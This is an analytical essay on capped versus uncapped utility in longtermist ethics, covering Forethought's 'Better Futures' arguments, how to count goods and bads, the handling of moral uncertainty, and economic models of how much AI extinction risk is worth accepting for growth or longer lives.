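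If utility has a low cap, scale can make up for poor quality. A civilization that spread across 10^22 stars, roughly the number within reach, and achieved only a billionth of the possible good at each would still produce 10^13 times as much good as an ideal society around one star. If the ideal society's value is half the cap, the larger civilization's value is close to the cap.

The product model has drawn criticism for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* cites spreading suffering wildlife through space and ignoring the interests of digital beings, and warns that increasing humanity's power could then do harm. If a civilization scores 0.9 on four factors and −0.9 on the fifth, the product is −0.59. Moorhouse explains in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the essays set bad futures aside to keep the argument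 focused, not because they are very unlikely. He adds that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than today's world.

Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), a summary of the essay. If very many factors must all go right, fixing a few will not prevent failure. Most of the value at stake is then in worlds where things tend to go right, so it is especially worthwhile to prevent catastrophes that would derail those worlds. MacAskill replied that improving the future could still be worthwhile if there are about five factors rather than a hundred. He accepted Shulman's reasoning where success is easy because people converge on good values, but not where it is easy because value is capped. In that case, one would first have to compare how much is at stake under capped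 and uncapped theories.

### What refusing the gamble implies

Most of the appeal of low caps comes from the "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill discussed a version in which society never leaves the solar system and ends in about five billion years. If value grows in proportion to resources, this utopia achieves about one part in 10^22 of the value possible. A gamble with a slightly larger chance than one in 10^22 of an ideal society around every reachable star, and extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guarantee of the utopia. MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

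Tyler John, another participant, asked whether the only problem was the tiny probability. MacAskill answered by comparing a guaranteed utopia with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. On a linear view, the gamble's expected value is twice that of the guaranteed utopia. MacAskill thought it would be problematic to choose the gamble. But he said that views on which value diminishes are also very problematic, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

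On the curve V/(V + k), the sure utopia is better than this gamble whenever k is below 18 utopias. Refusing the gamble therefore implies only that one utopia has more than about 5% of the maximum value, or about 8% on the exponential curve. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to a still safer intuition, that no future is good enough to justify giving up the utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This requires only that the utopia have at least 0.1% of the maximum value. Someone could therefore refuse both gambles and still think that improving the future could add far more value than preventing extinction.

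Mogensen asked in the symposium why the ceiling could not be suitably high. MacAskill agreed that it could in principle, but said that people who believe in a ceiling probably do so because of common-sense intuitions, which put it very low by cosmic standards. He thought the solar-system utopia would then be more than halfway to the ceiling. Anyone who accepts this must prefer that utopia to a coin toss between extinction and a future of any size and quality, which is a much stronger intuition than refusing a 90% risk of extinction.

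Mogensen also cited the axioms of expected utility theory as a reason to bound utility, but they do not determine where the bound should be. A bounded utility function with k at 10^30 utopias satisfies the axioms as well as one with k at a single utopia, yet it is almost linear over everything humanity could do. The paradoxes of unbounded utility therefore do not support the claim that survival is nearly all that matters.

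Other replies suggest that the intuition about the gamble may not be about a cap. Lukas Gloor said the utopia appeals to him because it gives existing people continuity. Many people do not have goals that need vast resources, so a larger future would add little for them, whereas extinction would kill them. The summary of *No Easy Eutopia* reduces this problem by defining value in terms of extinction "in a few hundred years", so the gamble doesn't kill anyone now alive.

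David Manheim asked whether nearly identical lives add less value than very different ones. If they do, a limited number of people could achieve most of the possible value, which would be a reason for a low cap that doesn't depend on how people react to gambles. John found it strange that a trillion people should be great but any more pointless, and Seth Herd asked whose life counts for less if value is not a simple sum. MacAskill concluded that diminishing value slightly weakens the case for prioritizing the long-term future, but not nearly enough to defeat it.

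### Two ways to count bads

Forethought sets aside views that cap the value of the whole universe, which it regards as linear in practice. It argues that views that cap the difference humanity makes are usually fussy, even when the cap is low. Whether such a view is fussy depends on how it combines good and bad things.

Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each would cancel out on a linear view. Let f be a curve that is 0 at 0 and flattens toward a ceiling. There are two ways to apply it:

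- Separate counting: value = f(g) + f(−b).
- Joint counting: value = f(g − b).

The function f(x) = x/(|x| + 1) runs from −1 to 1. If x is measured in solar-system utopias, one utopia gets exactly half the maximum value. A civilization that filled 10^22 star systems and devoted one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things would produce almost 10^22 units of good (g) and one unit of bad (b), so f(g) would be almost 1 and f(−b) would be −1/2. If good and bad are valued separately and then added, the civilization's total value is about 1/2, and any more bad things would stop it from being mostly-great. One part in 10^22 of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

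In the next table, the column for separate counting without a floor uses the same curve for goods but subtracts one point for each unit of bad.

| Share of resources that produces bads | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor | Joint, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10^23 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 in 10^22 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10^21 | 0.09 | −9 | 1 |
| 1% | 10^−20 | −10^20 | 1 |
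| 49% | 10^−23 | −5 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 51% | −10^−23 | −5 × 10^21 | −1 |

If good and bad things are counted separately, and there is a floor on how much the bad things can count against a future, then a vast civilization that is 99% good is hardly better than extinction. Saving it is worth almost nothing. Halving its bad things is also worth almost nothing, and only removing nearly all of them would help.

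This result depends on treating goods and bads symmetrically, but most departures from symmetry make the view fussier still, as the column without a floor shows. The opposite departure is to cap bads more tightly than goods. If bads could subtract at most 0.2, a large enough civilization would be worth about 0.8 even if 99% of its resources produced suffering. Forethought rejects such views as entirely implausible.

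Raising the cap would also help, but the view would then no longer fit the intuition that motivated the cap. For the civilization with 1% bads to be mostly-great, k would have to be about 10^20 utopias. A single common-sense utopia would then have only about 10^−20 of the maximum value, and on this view it would again be better to give it up for a small chance of something larger.

Forethought's example also assumes that humanity spreads across all 10^22 stars. A society with 1% bads is worth 0.49 if it fills one star system, 0.82 if it fills ten, and 0.49 again if it fills a hundred. A small civilization can therefore be mostly-great despite some bad things, so whether the view is fussy depends on how likely humanity is to stay small. Forethought thinks wide settlement of space is feasible and even likely. On these figures, separate counting also has the strange implication that ten star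 systems of a society are better than a hundred of the same society, even though each one would be well worth having on its own.

Counting goods and bads separately also requires defining what counts as one good or one bad thing. OscarD, a commenter on the summary, found the method implausible partly because the unit could be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. If the unit is a moment, every headache in a happy life counts as a bad. If it is a life, a civilization in which every life is worth living contains no bads, even if people often have headaches. The sizes of g and b, and therefore the value of the future, can depend entirely on this choice.

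### Tipping the scale

Joint counting avoids these problems, and with a low cap on the difference humanity makes, it gives the easygoing view that Forethought was looking for. A future with a substantial share of bad things can still have close to the best possible value. But when goods and bads almost balance, the view becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in either. In the table, moving 2% of resources from good uses to bad ones takes the civilization from almost the best possible value to almost the worst.

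Forethought calls this scale-tipping. Its example is a future with a million galaxies of bad things and just enough galaxies of good things to balance them, which makes it equal in value to extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes this future mostly-great, because f(g − b) rises from f(0) to f(1). It seems strange that such a small addition to so much suffering and happiness could make so large a difference. On a linear view, the addition is also worth one utopia, but one utopia is a minute part of what humanity could achieve.

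OscarD suggested multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number, concave for good worlds and linear for bad ones. In Forethought's example, the extra utopia barely changes the average, so it barely changes the value. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale-tipping, and said it was the simplest kind of variable-value view, which Ng proposed, with linearity added for bad worlds. MacAskill objected that the view violates separability, probably makes near-term extinction look very good, and will be linear in practice unless it applies to the difference humanity makes. OscarD agreed that these are important weaknesses.

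The proposal also lacks one of the main attractions of a low cap. Because average welfare multiplies everything else, adding people cannot make up for mediocre lives. If the best feasible lives are a hundred times as good as those in the common-sense utopia, the utopia's value cannot exceed 1% of the maximum, however many people live in it.

### The case against a floor

A floor on badness is a serious problem on either way of counting. Consider a world that contains 100 units of suffering and nothing good, and so has a value of −0.990 on the curve used above. No amount of further suffering can lower that value by more than 0.0099. On separate counting, a hundredth of a unit of happiness adds the same amount, so slightly more happiness than that would outweigh any amount of additional suffering.

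On joint counting, people in the same world could take a gamble that either adds unlimited suffering or adds enough good to bring the total back to zero. Forethought uses a 50–50 gamble to illustrate the problem, but on this curve the gamble is worth taking at any chance of success above 1%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches the same conclusion using a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology could either painlessly prevent this future or make it ten times as large. According to the essay, it is at least fairly plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger future is below 10%, which would mean that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad. But if the original future has a value of −0.5 on the curve with a floor, the larger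 one has a value of −0.91, and people should accept up to a 55% chance of it.

Beckstead and Thomas also consider the mirror image of the devil's trades. A theory is negatively timid if it sometimes refuses an enormous reduction in the size of a possible harm because the harm would become slightly more likely. Under expected utility theory, this requires a lower bound on utility. For instance, if n years of misery have utility −n/(n + 100), a 90% chance of 1,000 years is worse than an 80% chance of any number of years, even 10^80. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate. They also point out that negative timidity implies extreme risk-seeking when outcomes are very bad, which they find especially implausible.

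Without a floor on utility, recklessness returns. A negatively reckless person would choose many years of suffering for certain over an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more such years. Beckstead and Thomas find this roughly as counterintuitive as recklessness about goods, and they expect it to cause similar problems. For example, a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes are unhappy lives has an expected utility of minus infinity if badness has no limit. Someone who adopts a ceiling to escape such paradoxes therefore has the same reason to adopt a floor, even though intuitions about suffering count strongly against doing so.

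### When extinction looks better than survival

If value has a ceiling but no floor, very bad futures can outweigh any good that survival might bring. *Beyond Existential Risk* supposes that a common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling. The value of a civilization that used all 10^22 star systems to produce as much suffering as possible would then be at least 10^22 times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. If the chance of such a future is greater than one in 10^22, survival has negative expected value, however likely a utopia is.

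The argument also holds for less terrible futures. A one-in-a-billion chance that a galaxy's worth of stars supports only suffering would subtract about 500 points, while the best possible future adds only one. On a linear view, good futures of the same size could make up for this risk. The low ceiling rules this out because it limits the value of good futures but not the disvalue of bad ones.

Forethought presents this mainly as a problem for views that count goods and bads jointly. But separate counting without a floor, which Forethought calls perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view, more easily implies that extinction is better. In the table, a civilization in which 99% of resources do good is worth −10^20. Joint counting ranks extinction higher only if there is some chance that the bad outweighs the good, whereas separate counting can rank it above a future that almost everyone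 would be glad to live in.

The exponential curve, 1 − exp(−V/k), leads to the same difficulty in a more extreme form. It does allow an easygoing view that is missing from Forethought's argument. A known background does not change how the curve ranks gambles, so the cap can apply to the whole universe and still be low in practice, without the violations of stochastic dominance that affect difference-making views. If k is one utopia, the common-sense utopia achieves 63% of the possible gain, however many other civilizations exist. But below zero the curve falls faster and faster. One unit of net suffering has a value of −1.7, ten units about −22,000, and a hundred about −3 × 10^43. A chance of one in 10^43 that humanity creates a hundred units of net suffering would therefore outweigh a guaranteed utopia.

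MacAskill and his co-authors treat such verdicts as evidence against these views, not as a reason to seek extinction. They also note that even a view without a floor could favour human survival if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and would be more likely than we are to create terrible futures.

Extinction would also not be the best available aim on a view with a ceiling and no floor. Reducing the probability of the worst futures has the same benefit as extinction but keeps the good futures, so the view would rank a world that had removed those risks above an empty one. It would prioritize realistic projects by how much each could reduce the chance of vast suffering. Work that made humanity more likely to survive but left that chance unchanged in the surviving futures would count as harmful.

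## Dividing belief between capped and uncapped theories

Few people who have weighed the arguments about a cap will be certain which side is right. Suppose a donor with $10,000 to spend on AI safety or bednets gives 10% credence to an uncapped theory and 90% to a capped theory with the exponential curve 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is 10^7. In the earlier model, which counts the good in human history so far as 10^10 long happy lives, cutting a 10% extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 trillion present lives on the uncapped theory and 10,000 on the capped one. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, achieving that cut through AI safety costs as much as saving 2.5 million people with bednets. AI safety is therefore the better use of the money on the uncapped theory, and bednets are better on the capped one.

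With the gentler curve V/(V + k), both theories would favour AI safety, so the donor would face no conflict over it. With k at 10^10, the conflict would instead arise over asteroid surveys, which only the uncapped theory ranks above bednets.

### Two scales, two verdicts

One approach treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. The donor multiplies each theory's utility for an option by their credence in that theory, then adds the results. But multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a positive number changes none of its rankings, so the theories themselves don't determine how many units of one equal a unit of the other. The donor has to choose a common scale, for instance by stipulating that the difference in value between two particular outcomes is the same in both theories.

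If saving a life today has the same value under both theories, the reduction in risk is worth 0.1 × 10^13 + 0.9 × 10^4 lives, or about a trillion. AI safety is then by far the better option, and it would still be better if the donor's credence in the uncapped theory were only one in four million.

If the two theories are instead scaled to agree on the difference in value between extinction and survival, a life saved today is worth 10^−17 of that difference on the uncapped theory and 10^−8 on the capped one. The capped figure is a tenth of 1/k because saving the life adds almost no value unless extinction follows, which has a 10% chance. The capped theory then accounts for almost all the value of saving lives, and the reduction in risk is worth only about 11,000 lives saved. Bednets are the better choice unless the donor's credence in the uncapped theory is above 99.6%. The choice of scale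 therefore matters far more than the donor's degree of belief.

### Three theories and four outcomes

Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, gives an example that divides credence equally among three forms of utilitarianism. One has no cap, one caps value above and below, and one caps it only above. The two capped theories agree about all futures at least as good as extinction.

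| Outcome | No cap | Cap above and below | Cap above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With extinction fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the average value of common-sense utopia across the three theories is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, though none of the theories gives it a value close to this. A guarantee of the utopia is then as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future and a 46.7% chance of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses moral uncertainty to argue against dividing futures into near-best ones and nearly worthless ones. Forethought's point suggests that a person who is unsure which theory is right will place many futures in between.

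Forethought calls this choice of scale entirely arbitrary and tests others on a pair of options:

- The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best future, 90% of common-sense utopia and 5% of extinction.
- The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of the worst future.

The next table shows the average scores. For each scale except range, Forethought reports which option wins. The scores and the winner for range were calculated for this report from the values above. Scores are comparable only within a row.

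| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| Gap from worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Standard deviation (variance) | About equal | About equal | Safety, narrowly |
| Pairwise judgments | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

On the first scale, the theory with only an upper cap determines the result, because a 10% chance of the worst future is a loss of 1,000 on that theory. Range scaling shrinks the theory's values until the distance between its worst and best futures is the same as on the other theories. A 10% chance of the worst future is then a loss of a tenth of the range, however terrible that future is, and the upside-focused option moves slightly ahead.

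Pairwise scaling compares two theories at a time. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the uncapped theory and the theory capped only above, so Forethought assumes that the worst future is equally bad on both. This assumption multiplies the uncapped theory's values by 10,000. The two capped theories assign the same values to good futures, so their values don't change. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the uncapped theory and 1 on the others, and a 70% chance of it outweighs everything else.

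Variance scaling gives every theory the same standard deviation over some fixed probability distribution of outcomes, and the result can depend heavily on that distribution. Suppose it gives the best future a 1% chance, common-sense utopia 50%, and extinction nearly all the rest. If the worst future has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the upside-focused option wins by 1.35 to 0.80. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the safety-focused option wins, and the upside-focused one is worse than extinction. This is because making the worst future less likely lowers the standard deviation of the theory capped only above. That theory's values are then scaled up, so the value it assigns to a 10% chance of the worst future counts for more.

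Forethought tentatively concludes that uncapped theories should have more influence than capped ones on choices among options that are all better than extinction, because variance and pairwise scaling both make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on uncapped theories. This does not always favour reducing extinction risk. The upside-focused option has four times the extinction risk of the safety-focused one but still ranks higher on the uncapped theory, because that theory assigns common-sense utopia almost no value compared with the best future.

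### When the universe turns out to be larger

Forethought objects to any scale that depends on the best or worst feasible future, including range scaling. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Forethought finds it absurd that, under range scaling, someone who learned this would give the uncapped theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects had not changed.

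Suppose the donor is 99.9% confident in the uncapped theory and sets the scale by the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, which they believe is an Earth-only future of 10^17 lives. Reducing the risk is then worth about 10 million present lives, so they choose AI safety. Now suppose they learn that a future a billion times larger was possible, although their project would still protect only the Earth-only one. The value of reducing the risk falls to 10,000 lives, and they switch to bednets. This is strange because the news would not affect the choice under either theory alone.

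Variance scaling avoids the problem only if the probability distribution stays fixed when people learn more about the universe. If they revise it to include larger futures, the uncapped theory's standard deviation grows and its weight shrinks in the same way. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson also objects that variance scaling can recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration ranks below the opposite choices.

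Pairwise scaling has some independent support. Tarsney argues that theories with enough principles in common often allow precise comparisons, even if there is no general way to compare Kantianism with utilitarianism. Capped and uncapped forms of utilitarianism have a great deal in common.

However, the two theories could be made to agree at more than one point, and the donor must choose which to use. It seems natural for both to place the same value on the first happy life in an otherwise empty world. But human history, at 1,000 times k, has already brought value close to the cap, so under the capped theory one more life now adds about 10^−434 as much as the first one did. The capped theory would then have practically no influence, and the donor would choose AI safety on almost any credence in the uncapped theory. This is another case in which a large amount of existing value shrinks the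 absolute stakes under a cap.

### How recklessness spreads

Beckstead and Thomas show that no choice of scale can protect an agent of this kind from recklessness. They assume that the agent and each theory rank gambles by expected utility, and that the agent respects a Pareto principle for theories. Under this principle, if every theory the agent gives any credence to ranks gamble A at least as high as gamble B, the agent does not prefer B. If, in addition, at least one of those theories ranks A higher, the agent prefers A.

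Harsanyi's theorem, which Kosonen used to criticize capped theories, then applies with theories in place of people. The agent's utility function must be a weighted sum,

u = α1u1 + α2u2 + … + αnun,

where every weight α is positive. If even one of the functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either, so the agent is reckless. The weights can be as small as anyone likes.

Giving the uncapped theory less weight only means that it takes a larger payoff for that theory to decide the choice. An agent might have to choose between a guaranteed future of 10^17 lives and a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^52 lives and extinction otherwise. If both theories agree on the gap in value between extinction and the smaller future, then on the uncapped theory the gamble is worth 10^26 times as much as the guarantee, so a credence above about one in 10^26 in that theory is enough to make the agent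 gamble. If the theories instead agree on the gap between extinction and the larger future, an agent with 10% credence in the uncapped theory keeps the guarantee. But the same agent would gamble on a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^70 lives.

The result relies on the Pareto principle, which is most plausible when the probabilities of outcomes do not depend on which theory is true. It also has exceptions, in which one theory counts more of a good as worse without limit, and so cancels out the theory that counts it as better.

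Beckstead and Thomas think it is hard to give reckless theories zero credence, given the problems with the alternatives. If so, the paradoxes of unbounded utility return even for someone who is almost certain that utility is capped, which weakens one of the main reasons for accepting a cap. They add that we could also take the result as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

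If an agent has any credence in an uncapped theory, a large enough future can justify spending on a tiny reduction in extinction risk. But by the same reasoning, the agent would abandon that spending for an even smaller chance of a larger payoff, including an infinite one.

### Delegates instead of averages

The simplest way to avoid averaging is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) points out that the verdict then depends on how finely one divides the theories. This is a particular problem for capped theories, because each value of k gives a different one. Someone with 40% credence in the uncapped theory and 3% in each of 20 capped ones would have to follow the uncapped theory, although they think it is probably false.

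Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Bostrom proposed in 2006, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

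In Forethought's example of how such a negotiation could work, the third of delegates representing the uncapped theory would vote for the upside-focused option, and the other two thirds would vote for the safety-focused one. Forethought then adds a compromise option with a 40% chance of the best future, a 45% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction.

| Theory | Lottery between the original options | Compromise |
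|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Cap above and below | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Cap above only | −333 | 0.76 |

All the delegates do better with the compromise than with the lottery. They can know this without a common scale, since each compares only numbers from their own theory. Yet the compromise has three times the extinction risk of the option that two thirds of them originally supported. A parliament in which most delegates favour a cap may therefore accept more extinction risk to avoid something its members consider worse.

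A theory cannot gain delegates by treating more decisions as enormously important, so the parliament resists takeover by a reckless theory with little support. However, the parliament's rankings can be circular. With three equally credible theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the parliament votes on each decision separately, it can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. A single vote on all of life's decisions would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding recklessness almost requires accepting intransitivity, since the choice is between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity.

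### Splitting the money

Money is easier to divide between theories than a choice between two futures. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* examines a bargaining approach in which imaginary agents for each theory receive a share of the donor's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory, and may then trade with one another. The institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor for whom it seems appropriate to give 60% of her earnings to global health and 40% to future generations, matching her credences in two theories that disagree only about where the money should go.

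On this approach, the donor with 10% credence in the uncapped theory would spend $1,000 on AI safety and $9,000 on bednets. A standard formula from bargaining theory, the Nash solution, gives nearly the same answer. It maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and if we raise each gain to the power of the theory's credence, the quantity to maximize is about

x^0.1 × (1 − x)^0.9,

where x is the share spent on AI safety. The maximum is at x = 0.1. Changing the units of either theory's utility multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the answer does not depend on a common scale. Nor does it depend on how large the future is, provided that the two theories still disagree.

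In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt study the Nash bargaining solution as a general method for handling moral uncertainty. In an early version of the paper, they found that theories with tiny credence and very high stakes were somewhat less prone to dominate under bargaining than under averaging, but they tentatively judged averaging to be better overall. In the later version, they leave the question open. They find that bargaining has many of the advantages people hope for, but that averaging has them too if the common scale comes from the structure of the theories.

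### Bargains struck before the facts are known

In a more speculative bargain, delegates trade before anyone knows how large the universe is. Suppose it is equally likely that humanity could create at most 10^17 lives or at most 10^52, and that a delegate for the uncapped theory controls 10% of the donor's money in either case. Influence in the larger universe matters about 10^35 times as much to this delegate, who would give up the whole 10% in the smaller universe for one extra percentage point in the larger one. A delegate for a theory with a low cap, to whom the two cases matter about equally, would accept. If the universe turns out to be the smaller one, all $10,000 goes to bednets.

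Even 10^52 lives may be few compared with the number that once seemed possible, for example in a universe that could support unlimited computation. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) restates an argument that a total utilitarian should perhaps give up influence in our universe, as if they had agreed to trade it for influence in much larger ones. Forethought likewise mentions that uncapped theories might then have very little influence on what we do, and offers this as a way to resist its own conclusion.

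In these bargains, the uncapped theory loses influence when the universe turns out to be smaller than expected, whereas under range scaling it loses weight when the universe turns out to be larger.

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* allows that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. An obvious reason is that nobody made the deal. Some decision theories recommend following whatever policy one would have chosen before learning the facts, and these might support honouring the deal anyway. But someone who discovers they can still save 10^17 lives may see no reason to let a hypothetical agreement stop them.

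The bargain also requires someone to find out which universe we live in. A donation made today takes effect in that universe, whichever it is. As long as an unlimited future has some probability, the delegate for the uncapped theory keeps the influence they bargained for in that possibility, and will want the donor to act now in case it is real.

Basing decisions on capped theories would not always end spending on extinction risk. Under the utility function V/(V + k) with k = 10^10, AI safety would still rank above bednets, though asteroid surveys would not.

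Delegates for some capped theories would also have influence to trade. If the cap applies to the whole universe and follows this curve, extinction loses far less of the scale in a crowded universe than in an empty one, so a delegate for such a theory would give up influence in a crowded universe to gain it in an empty one. If humanity's future would be the same in both universes, the uncapped delegate would agree in return for slightly more influence than it gave up. The uncapped delegate would then decide how much to spend on preventing extinction in a crowded universe.

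## Capped utility from consumption in economic models of AI risk

Economists who study AI often weigh the risk of extinction against faster economic growth, rather than against saving lives today. Their utility functions may cap how much a person can gain from consuming more, but this is different from a cap on how much good the world can contain. A cap on gains from consumption makes avoiding extinction more important, because people who are already fairly rich would gain little from becoming vastly richer but would still lose their lives in an extinction.

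### A ceiling on what consumption can add

The standard formula for the utility of a year of life with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−g)/(1−g).

The number g measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū is the value of being alive. Death has utility 0. If g is 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the second term.

- If g is below 1, c^(1−g) grows without limit, and so does utility. With g = 0.5, for example, the second term is twice the square root of c.
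- If g is 1, utility grows very slowly but still has no limit.
- If g is above 1, c^(1−g) shrinks towards 0 as consumption rises. Since 1 − g is negative, the second term is a negative number that climbs towards 0, and utility never exceeds ū. With g = 2, the formula is ū − 1/c.

Without the constant ū, every life would count as worse than death when g is above 1. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets ū using estimates of the value of a statistical life. US estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. If we measure consumption so that today's American average is 1, today's utility is 6, which makes ū equal to 6 when g = 1 and 7 when g = 2. With g = 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the maximum utility of a year of life.

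Suppose AI would either kill everyone, with probability d, or multiply everyone's consumption by ten. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − d) × u(10) exceeds u(1), so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − u(1)/u(10).

- With g = 1, u(10) is 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, and the largest acceptable risk is 28%.
- With g = 2, u(10) is 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the largest acceptable risk is 13%.

The difference grows with the size of the prize.

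| Rise in consumption | Largest acceptable risk, g = 1 | Largest acceptable risk, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Millionfold | 70% | 14% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% |

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, that ratio is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra consumption.

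With g = 1, the value of a year is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With g = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is only 5, so society should not use the AI at all, even with g = 1. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

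The rule also implies that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With g = 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times that person's annual consumption, so they would accept the 2% annual risk.

In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. In some versions, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

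| g | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With g = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%, half the figure in the one-period example, because people would have become richer even without AI. With g at 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of g above 1.

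These models assume that the AI either works as intended or kills everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes this line of work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them.

### Why longer lives weaken the effect

The ceiling limits how much utility higher consumption can add to each year of life, but it doesn't limit the gain from living longer. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as being in the same units as the risk of extinction. If AI also doubled the length of everyone's life in the one-period example, and later years counted as much as earlier ones, the largest acceptable risk would be 64% with g = 1 and 57% with g = 2. The cap hardly matters in this case because most of the benefit comes from longer lives rather than higher consumption.

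The rise is smaller in Jones's second model because it discounts the future. Without AI, the death rate and the discount rate together reduce an endless future to the equivalent of 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years. This gain alone would justify a 25% risk, even if AI added nothing to consumption.

If AI lengthens lives, a more patient society could accept a much larger risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future is worth about 180 years without AI and 2,000 with it, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with g = 3. If AI does not lengthen lives, patience lowers the acceptable risk. With g = 2, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption, because society risks more future years and gains none.

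*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers a larger gain in lifespan and counts only people who already exist. If they have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400, developing it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Bostrom also tries a curve on which extra years gradually count for less, at a rate set by a parameter g. He uses an estimate of 0.26 from health economics, and because this is below 1, the curve has no upper limit. For the same choice without discounting, the curve lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%.

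Capping the value of extra years of life would change the result much more. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, which holds that living far beyond about 70 adds little value. On this view, a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 would gain almost nothing from living longer, but could still gain from a better quality of life. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence.

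Other benefits that don't come from higher consumption would also raise the acceptable risk. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that an objective limited to consumption, aggregate utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. The low figures in Jones's first two columns therefore apply only if greater wealth is AI's main benefit.

### A cap on each year, with no cap on the total

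Jones sums utility over everyone alive and over time. Each person-year can contribute at most ū, but the number of person-years has no limit, so a cap on consumption utility does not prevent recklessness about the number of lives.

Suppose humanity expects a future of 10^17 lives, and AI would either double that number or cause extinction. If only utility from consumption is capped, the gamble is worth taking at any extinction risk below 50%. Jones gets the same figure for doubling life expectancy in a population with a constant number of births. Now suppose the cap applies to total good, V, so that utility is V/(V + k), and that k and the good in human history both equal 10^10 lives. The largest acceptable risk is then about one in ten million, because the first 10^17 lives already bring utility very close to the cap.

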